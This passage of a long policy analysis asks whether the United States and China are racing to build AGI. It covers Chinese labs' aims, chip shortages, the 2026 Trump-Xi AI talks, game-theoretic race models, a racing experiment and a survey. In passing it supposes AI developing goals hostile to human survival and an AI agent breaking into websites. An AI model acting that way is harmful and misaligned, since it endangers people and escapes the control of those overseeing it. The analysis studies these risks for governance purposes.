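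Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese developers have let anyone download many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with seeking a decisive strategic advantage. But releasing models is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and the company could stop once it was ahead.

### Companies that say they want AGI

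DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all named AGI as a goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the eventual aim. By November 2026 the heads of Chinese laboratories were talking about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one, which then does the same. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea".

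This is the most important evidence on the other side, because self-improvement would make a lead of a few months valuable. It also has an ordinary commercial explanation, since a model that helps train its successor lowers engineering costs. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's speech doesn't fit that impression, though one executive's speech is weak evidence about an industry.

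Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI would be. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a general intelligence needs a body and must act in the physical world. A government that followed their advice would spend its AGI money on robots, which would look to a foreign analyst like an effort to spread existing AI through the economy rather than to build AGI.

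The small gap between the two countries' models suggests Chinese companies are at least trying hard. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that China's best models had trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. R1 trailed o1 by four months, at the short end of that range. In September, researchers at Chinese laboratories still considered themselves months or more behind, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

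A country can stay seven months behind the leader without trying to overtake it, though it has to advance just as fast. At AGI-Next, a January 2026 summit that Zhipu held with Tsinghua University, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that once someone has proved a method workable, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months, and with very few chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he added that China lacks enough people willing to bet on unproven ideas. A country that follows in this way could remain close behind for years without ever being first. This would do little to reassure an American official who believes that the contest might be decided in seven months.

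The strongest talk of rivalry within the government comes from the security services. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay calling AI the "core engine" of a technological revolution and the main battleground with the United States, according to Mint. Mint concludes that the people building and regulating Chinese AI won't slow down while America improves its own. Chen's worries, though, were mostly about the Communist Party's hold on power. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, lists them as deepfakes and foreign influence operations first, then cyberattacks, and notes that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen does see a contest with America, but the reported passages describe it as a contest over AI in general and don't single out AGI.

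### Too few chips, or a different aim?

Perhaps China would be racing to AGI if it had the chips. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and said that serving customers already used most of Chinese laboratories' capacity. Kahl's figures for shares of world compute imply a ratio of only about seven, so Lin may have meant the largest training clusters, or been speaking loosely. Yao Shunyu named chip-printing machines and software as the main bottlenecks, and counted electricity as a Chinese strength. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital to bet everything on scale.

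All of this explains the companies' behavior better than the government's. A government that badly wanted AGI would have more reason to gather its chips in one place if it had few of them than if it had many, and Beijing hasn't done so. In the summer of 2025, after Washington had again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They were giving up computing power in the short run to help Chinese chipmakers, which is hard to reconcile with a race to build AGI. Beijing's interest in diffusion is also older than the chip shortage. Internet+ dates from 2015, seven years before the chip controls, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the AI+ Initiative closely matches how the party imagined AI six years ago.

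China's leaders might also have made the H20 decision because they expect the contest to last fifteen years and will accept a slower start in exchange for a chip industry that nobody could cut off. On balance, the government seems to be holding back mostly by choice, and the companies mostly because they lack good chips. If so, a sudden supply of good chips would lead Alibaba and DeepSeek to train much larger models at once, and Americans would probably mistake this for a change of policy in Beijing.

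### Two governments' accounts of the same talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced agreements that included improving communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments described the later talks differently.

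| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents | Good use of "AI dialogue mechanisms" and joint prevention of misuse |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails", and humans to stay involved in military decisions | Closer coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

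The new American name for the dialogue may mean very little, because VOA, the US government's broadcaster, explains "super intelligence" as a term for what is commonly called AI. The name could still mislead, just as the Chinese term for AGI can. A Chinese official who reads it literally, as a plan to discuss machines cleverer than people, will conclude that Washington now sees superintelligence as the main goal of AI development.

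The incident channel would let either government warn the other when an AI system did something dangerous. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. For the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for sharing them. Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, attributes the channel to US officials and describes it only as possible.

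Such a channel is useful but poor evidence that nobody is racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be near the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

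On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on this kind of risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the original term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence. In 2025 China's internet regulator had already written that AI might make sudden leaps and compete with humanity for control.

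The article suggests that people near the top of the party take the idea of runaway AI seriously. Officials who believe in an intelligence explosion have reason to be careful, but also to want the first one to happen in China. *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy. On the day of the summit, *Guangming Daily*, another party paper, mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, but only in passing in an article about helping poorer countries use it.

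Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Global Times article doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's proposal without reporting whether Trump accepted it. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa carried an account in which Trump wanted wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, which sounds more like trade than guardrails. Bessent may have been restating an older agreement from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

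By 20 November, Washington had not published its own record of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The talks had not softened the dispute over chips either. On the day *Qiushi* printed its warning, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures.

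### How a misreading could start the race

China would need big data centres, home-made chips and good general models whether its government wanted to build AGI or only, as it says, to put AI in every factory and hospital. Foreign analysts can count the data centres, but they can't easily see how much of the computing inside serves customers and how much trains the next model. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead.

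An American official who can't tell whether China is racing to build AGI will probably plan as if it is, because missing a real programme seems worse than overreacting to an imaginary one. Washington then tightens its controls, and China responds by spending more on domestic chips, which looks like the programme the official feared. Paraná calls this a technological security dilemma. He was writing for a magazine whose owners would like the controls lifted, but his argument doesn't depend on their interests.

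When Sam Altman lobbied American intelligence officials in 2017, he claimed that Beijing had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch, Transformer reports, citing The New Yorker. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" it would have a clear path to being competitive. But hardly anything could refute this forecast. As long as no Chinese AGI programme appears, its defenders can say the party hasn't woken up yet, and if one does appear, they can say the forecast was right, even if American preparations prompted the programme.

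The opposite error is also possible. If Washington became convinced that China cares only about factories, it might miss early signs of a change, such as Chinese companies no longer publishing their best models or the state moving scarce chips to a single laboratory.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Global Times said he had a "hidden agenda" to cut China off from American hardware and know-how so that Washington could keep its lead, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, which cited Newsweek. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic does lobby for tighter chip controls. Many people in Beijing would therefore see an American offer to slow down as another attempt to win if those controls stayed in place.

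## What formal models say about rivalry and speed

Economists have built mathematical models of races since the 1970s, first for patents and later for AI. These models can show which assumptions make rivals reach a goal sooner, and by how much, but they can't show that rivalry did speed up AI, because the modelers choose the inputs. They are still useful because two people who disagree about racing can often use them to trace their disagreement to a single assumption.

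### Three laboratories, none of them trying harder

If a laboratory has a constant chance of making a breakthrough, at a rate of 0.1 a year, its expected wait is 1 divided by the rate, or 10 years. Three such laboratories working independently have a combined rate of 0.3, so the expected wait for the first breakthrough is about 3.3 years. The wait is shorter even though no laboratory works harder, because there are more attempts and only the first success counts.

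But three laboratories also cost three times as much as one. If they split one laboratory's budget equally, the result depends on how much a bigger budget helps.

| If the success rate grows with | Rate of each of the three | Expected wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of the budget | 0.058 | 5.8 years |
| The budget itself | 0.033 | 10 years |
| The square of the budget | 0.011 | 30 years |

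The last row may apply to frontier AI if a breakthrough needs one enormous cluster of chips. A country that spread its chips over many firms would then wait longer for one, no matter how hard the firms competed.

How much another laboratory adds also depends on how independent its approach is. Three laboratories that all pursue the same wrong idea will fail together, so the third adds little. But if they learn from each other's papers and products, each can raise the others' chances of success.

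### Whether a rival makes a laboratory try harder

Laboratories respond to each other, and economists' predictions of how they respond depend on details that look minor. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start. A new rival then lowers every firm's chance of winning, so each invests less. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde got the opposite result by assuming instead that firms pay year by year and stop when one of them wins. A new rival makes the race likely to end sooner, so a firm that raises its yearly spending expects to pay for fewer years, and each firm spends more per year.

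Suppose that the cost of research rises with the square of the success rate, that firms discount the future by 5 per cent a year, and that the prize in each model is just large enough for two rivals to choose a rate of 0.1 each. Their expected wait for a breakthrough is 5 years. When a third firm joins, each firm's rate falls to about 0.092 in Loury's model and rises to about 0.111 in Lee and Wilde's. The expected wait falls to 3.6 years in the first and 3.0 in the second. In both models, the third firm brings the breakthrough forward mostly because it adds another attempt. AI companies fit both models, since they commit money to data centres years ahead but pay salaries and electricity bills as they go.

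More firms do not necessarily mean more research. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, from *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, firms run several projects in parallel, and if two firms succeed, competition between them wipes out the profit. An extra project therefore pays only if every other project fails, whoever owns them. If each project has a one-in-ten chance of success and the prize is worth 20 times a project's cost, the seventh project is worth starting but the eighth isn't, so the industry runs seven projects whether it has one firm or seven.

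In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled races with several steps and found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when they are close. If each step is a coin toss, and the leader needs one more step while the follower needs three, the follower wins one time in eight. If the prize is worth 100 and staying in the race costs more than 12.5, the follower should quit, and the leader can then slow down. By this reasoning, a large American lead would slow both countries, while a gap of a few months would keep both at full effort. But the reasoning assumes that coming second is worth nothing, and a follower that can copy cheaply and sell to its own market has good reason to continue.

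Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined these effects in 2005 and found an inverted U in the patents of British firms, with innovation highest at an intermediate level of competition. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to escape competition that cuts their profits. Firms that are behind gain little by catching up if they would then face fierce competition. The first effect dominates when competition is low, and the second when it is high. Because Aghion's group measured competition by firms' profit margins, their curve doesn't show how many AI laboratories would be best, let alone how many countries.

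### Racing by giving up safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on the danger that the winner's invention will harm everyone, which patent models leave out. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

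A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes disaster likelier in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

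s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. More information usually makes things worse too. With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
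| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Extra teams also make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five.

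This model supports a claim about how much safety racers give up. Its scores determine who comes first, but its equations don't include time. People often cite it as if it showed that races make AI arrive sooner, but that conclusion requires a separate assumption about how giving up safety translates into months.

### A fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe.

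In one model, when the industry's total resources are held fixed and divided among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. For example, if two firms with 60 units each devote half to speed, the industry puts 60 units into speed and 60 into safety. If three firms with 40 units each devote 60 per cent to speed, the industry puts 72 units into speed and 48 into safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous, although total investment is unchanged. Among these models, this is the clearest case in which rivalry itself brings the date forward, as opposed to the extra money that rivals bring.

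The economists also find a critical market size. The expected value to a firm of achieving AGI, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, is positive below this number of firms and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

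Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. The winner's expected payoff is 60 − 80 = −20. A firm that stays out still has an expected loss of 80. If it joins with a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected loss falls to about 60, if its entry adds little to the danger. A chief executive could therefore sincerely call AI a threat to humanity, ask for regulation and keep building.

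The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model. UChicago Harris explains that in a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work while racing. In such a market, a tax on computing power could therefore both slow AGI and make it more dangerous.

Other assumptions reverse the effect of adding competitors. In *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three economists, players choose how recklessly to act. The danger arises once there are two players, but further players make everyone less reckless, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether an extra AI developer makes a race worse.

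### When a shared danger slows nobody

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), racers do not slow down as the danger grows. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and everyone survives with probability 0.7. The expected values are then 70 and 28, so coming first is still worth two and a half times as much as coming second. The ratio would be the same if the probability of survival were 0.1.

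The cancellation works only if a player's haste doesn't change the chance of survival. If waiting raised that chance from 0.7 to 0.9, the player would have a benefit to weigh against the lost prize. Whether haste changes the chance of survival may be the most important disagreement behind arguments about restraint. People have a selfish reason to wait if they think their own country's haste is a large part of the danger, but not if they think their country's actions won't affect whether a catastrophe happens.

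### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a company's haste can add to the danger, and measures the effect of racing in months. Three companies pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

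The three companies compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early makes a company more likely, but not certain, to win it. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three. The benefit of slower research is that it leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous stage.

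Gan calculates the reduction in hazard that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. (Hazard here is the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period.) If a common rule slowed all three companies together, the delay would cost them only 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount for receiving their money later. Some company wins the prize whatever the pace. A company that slows down alone needs much more:

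0.25 (discounting) + 0.50 (hazard) + 7.5 (prize) = about 8.3 percentage points a month

The hazard term is there because a company that slows alone reduces only its own third of the danger, and the prize term because it hands its rivals a head start. These are the main results:

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
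| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then made the prize just sensitive enough to speed for racing companies to choose the 50 per cent that goes with an 18-month takeoff. The model therefore shows how much the prize must matter if racing companies take 18 months, but not whether they would. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best common rule allows 0.72 per cent of computing for capability, and the takeoff period is about 48 months. If the chance is below about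 12 per cent, no prize of this kind would make the companies choose the assumed pace. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent, although those cover all possible futures and Gan's figure covers only a very fast one.

How much the race for the prize contributes to the haste also depends on the level of danger. When the danger is 75 per cent, removing that race closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if this is done first, but only 39 per cent if the companies have already been made to count the whole hazard. When the danger is 25 per cent, the shares are 69 and 20 per cent. Quoting the 91 per cent alone would be misleading, because the race for the prize and the companies' failure to count the whole hazard multiply each other's effects.

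### Why half the research takes only four months longer

In Gan's model, if a racing company halves its research share, from 50 to 25 per cent of its computing, the 18 months become 22.1 rather than 36, for two reasons.

First, research has diminishing returns. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing devoted to it, so half the computing gives about 71 per cent of the pace. If this were the only effect, the period would lengthen from 18 months to about 25.5.

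Secondly, the company's stock of computing doubles every six months whatever it does with it. Because of the square root, its research capacity doubles every twelve. The slower company reaches each later stage at a later date, when it has more chips, and so makes up some of the lost time. The total research needed stays the same, which gives

2^(T/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.59

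where T is the length of the period in months. Taking logarithms, T = 12 × log₂ 3.59 = 22.1.

By the same arithmetic, racing saves little time. A company that raised its research share from 50 per cent to the maximum of 95 would finish in 14.6 months, saving less than three and a half months. The common rule would have to cut research by a factor of more than 800 to stretch the period to 69 months, which is close to a ban. So in this model, moderate changes in research effort barely change the finish date while chips keep accumulating. A government that wanted to change the pace would have more effect by changing how fast chips accumulate, which Gan holds fixed.

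In Gan's model, as in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more companies make the race faster, but here the reason is that each new company gets its own chips instead of a share of a fixed stock. The result also depends on how danger grows with the number of companies. If each additional company adds its own full share of danger, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three companies and weakens as more join.

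The two models also differ on whether one company can slow the others by example. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down when a company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's calibration, rivals don't respond if one company slows down slightly. If it almost stops, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. A safety agreement that leaves each company free to set its own pace, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, doesn't slow the race in this model.

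Publishing everything slows the race in Gan's model. If every company released all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the race for the prize would disappear. In practice, companies release findings late and incompletely, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would read them too. All the players in his model are companies in one country competing for a commercial prize. A model of the United States and China would need different payoffs, including what each government thinks it would lose by coming second.

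### Two games for two governments

The usual model of a race between states is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risks. Both tend to accelerate if the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of the countries will build AGI, so they can cooperate to make it safer but not to prevent it.

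Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side's best response is to do what the other does, whether that is racing or holding back. They start from a premise held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival might bomb the data centres before the system was finished. The builders might also lose control of such a powerful system, and even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy. A government that saw these dangers would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too.

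The two games can differ in a single number. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values mirror them.

| American choice | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 1 |

The trust-dilemma numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, but with the payoffs for the two mixed outcomes swapped. Their table seems to have these reversed, since as printed, holding back would always be the better choice, which contradicts their text.

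In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the United States believes about China, because it yields 12 rather than 10 if China holds back and 1 rather than 0 if China races. In the trust dilemma, the better choice depends on *p*, the probability that China holds back. Restraint has an expected payoff of 10*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. Given the same payoffs, an American president who gives China a 20 per cent chance of holding back should hold back too, while one who gives it 5 per cent should race.

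Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. That holds for their numbers, but if the payoff for being left behind falls from the table's 0 to −20, the United States needs to be 72 per cent sure that China will hold back. Someone who fears Chinese domination much more than a dangerous race can therefore accept that the race is a trust dilemma and still refuse to trust China. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States will build a superintelligence if it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

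Advocates of racing can also reject the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents their position as a prisoner's dilemma, then objects, among other things, that one country's racing provokes others to race. In the table, American racing would therefore lower *p*. A government will underestimate what it could gain from restraint if it treats *p* as a fact about China when *p* partly depends on its own behaviour.

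### When a moratorium would serve both sides

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to identify when each game applies. In their model, a leading state and a lagging state each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of a catastrophe, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built.

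Four situations can result. If a catastrophe would be severe enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race, especially when they are nearly level. The trust dilemma arises between these two cases. In the fourth case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees no other chance of winning. This differs from the patent models in which a distant follower gives up, because here the follower can catch up by cutting corners on safety.

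In a simplified example, a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Two evenly matched states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause, but one could raise its chance to 90 per cent by racing. If a win by racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, that state's expected payoff from racing is 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C). This is less than the 0.5 it expects from pausing when C is above about 2, so the state should pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about twice as bad as a safe win is good. If racing raised its chance of winning only to 60 per cent, it should pause whenever C is above about 0.11, because it would give up less by pausing.

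Roussel and colleagues admit the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, though they think rising fear of AI is widening them. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 per cent comes from expert surveys in which answers varied widely. The assumption that a pause removes all danger is as important as that figure and harder to defend, because a government would eventually have to end the pause or keep enforcing it.

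A treaty would also have to deal with the danger, described by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more reckless. Restraint is safer when each side can check that the other is keeping its promise, but inspectors who visit a data centre to check this will probably also learn something about the rival's capability. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because such a project would be large enough to see from outside and could be kept separate from the computing that armies and hospitals use every day. Their argument would be less convincing if developers learned to spread training across many ordinary data centres, because the largest training runs would no longer stand out as they did in 2024.

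## Experiments and surveys on racing

Formal models predict what rivals would do if they thought the way the modellers assume. Experiments in which people race for money can test some of those assumptions, and surveys can measure how much the public wants to win. Both methods help answer whether competitors become reckless and whether talk of a race makes people want to go faster, but they do not measure the speed of real AI development.

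### A race between strangers for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired anonymous volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a point or two each round, with more for unsafe moves.

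Each unsafe move raised a player's risk of a "setback", which applied only to winners and wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had made three unsafe moves in nine rounds faced a 20 per cent risk.

For a nine-round race, the rules imply these expected earnings in points:

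| Your moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, the rest safe | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | All safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| All safe | All unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All unsafe | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player who makes a single unsafe move against a cautious rival wins the whole prize for a small risk, so the move is worthwhile even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. At every level of risk, a player whose rival is always reckless earns less by staying safe throughout than by being reckless too. In the 10 per cent group, two reckless players earn slightly more than two cautious ones, so unsafe play there was hardly a mistake.

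### What the players did

After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected safer play at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction.

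The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its players were more reckless in a simple comparison, but 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of players in the 60 per cent group. The difference is not significant in the main regression, which controls for nationality, age and sex.

That regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and its most interesting results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. Players tended to copy each other: the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise an even chance to about 70 per cent. In the researchers' preregistered model, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players probably did copy each other to some extent, but not necessarily out of fear or anger, since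 the payoffs rewarded them for matching a reckless rival.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that trailing players take more risk, is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han ran four versions of the regression that accounted for who was ahead, and trailing players took significantly more risk in only one of them (p = 0.048). That result applies to rounds after both players had moved safely. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with leaders more likely than trailing players to make another. Earlier tournament experiments found that people often gamble more when they have little chance of winning, so the idea is plausible, but this game adds little support for it.

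The researchers also simulated a population in which the more profitable strategies spread, and roughly reproduced the differences between the groups. The simulation fitted the results best when it included a lot of random behaviour. It offers a possible explanation of the results but is not separate evidence for them.

### From the game to companies and states

Because no group played without a rival, nobody can tell whether rivalry made people reckless or they would have taken the same chances for a £2 prize anyway. For the same reason, the game cannot show whether rivalry speeds up progress. Players who choose the unsafe move 58 per cent of the time, the overall average, advance about 29 per cent further than players who are always safe, but only because the experimenters made unsafe moves faster. Chance decided when the race ended, so nobody could finish sooner by hurrying. A real developer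 that skips safety work may save time, or may lose it later when something fails.

The risk in the game also fell only on the careless winner, whereas an AI accident could hurt competitors and bystanders too. A company that expects others to bear most of the harm has less reason to be careful than the players had. A government that fears a rival's accident has a reason to help the rival be careful, but the players had no such reason to help each other.

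The copying result probably applies better to companies than to states, because companies see each other's products and can react within weeks. But the players learned every round whether their rival had been unsafe, while neither companies nor governments can easily see which tests a competitor skipped. Governments can also negotiate, inspect and punish, whereas the players couldn't talk to each other. In both companies and governments, decisions pass through boards, lawyers or ministries, which may restrain a reckless leader or push a cautious one. The stakes are also far larger than the players' bonus of at most £5. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded Han's part of the work, but the researchers reported their failed predictions prominently.

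### An experiment with messages about China

The most direct test of race framing is a survey of Americans from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected a matched sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.

All of them read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles, which the researchers assigned at random:

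- A nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

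Respondents then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

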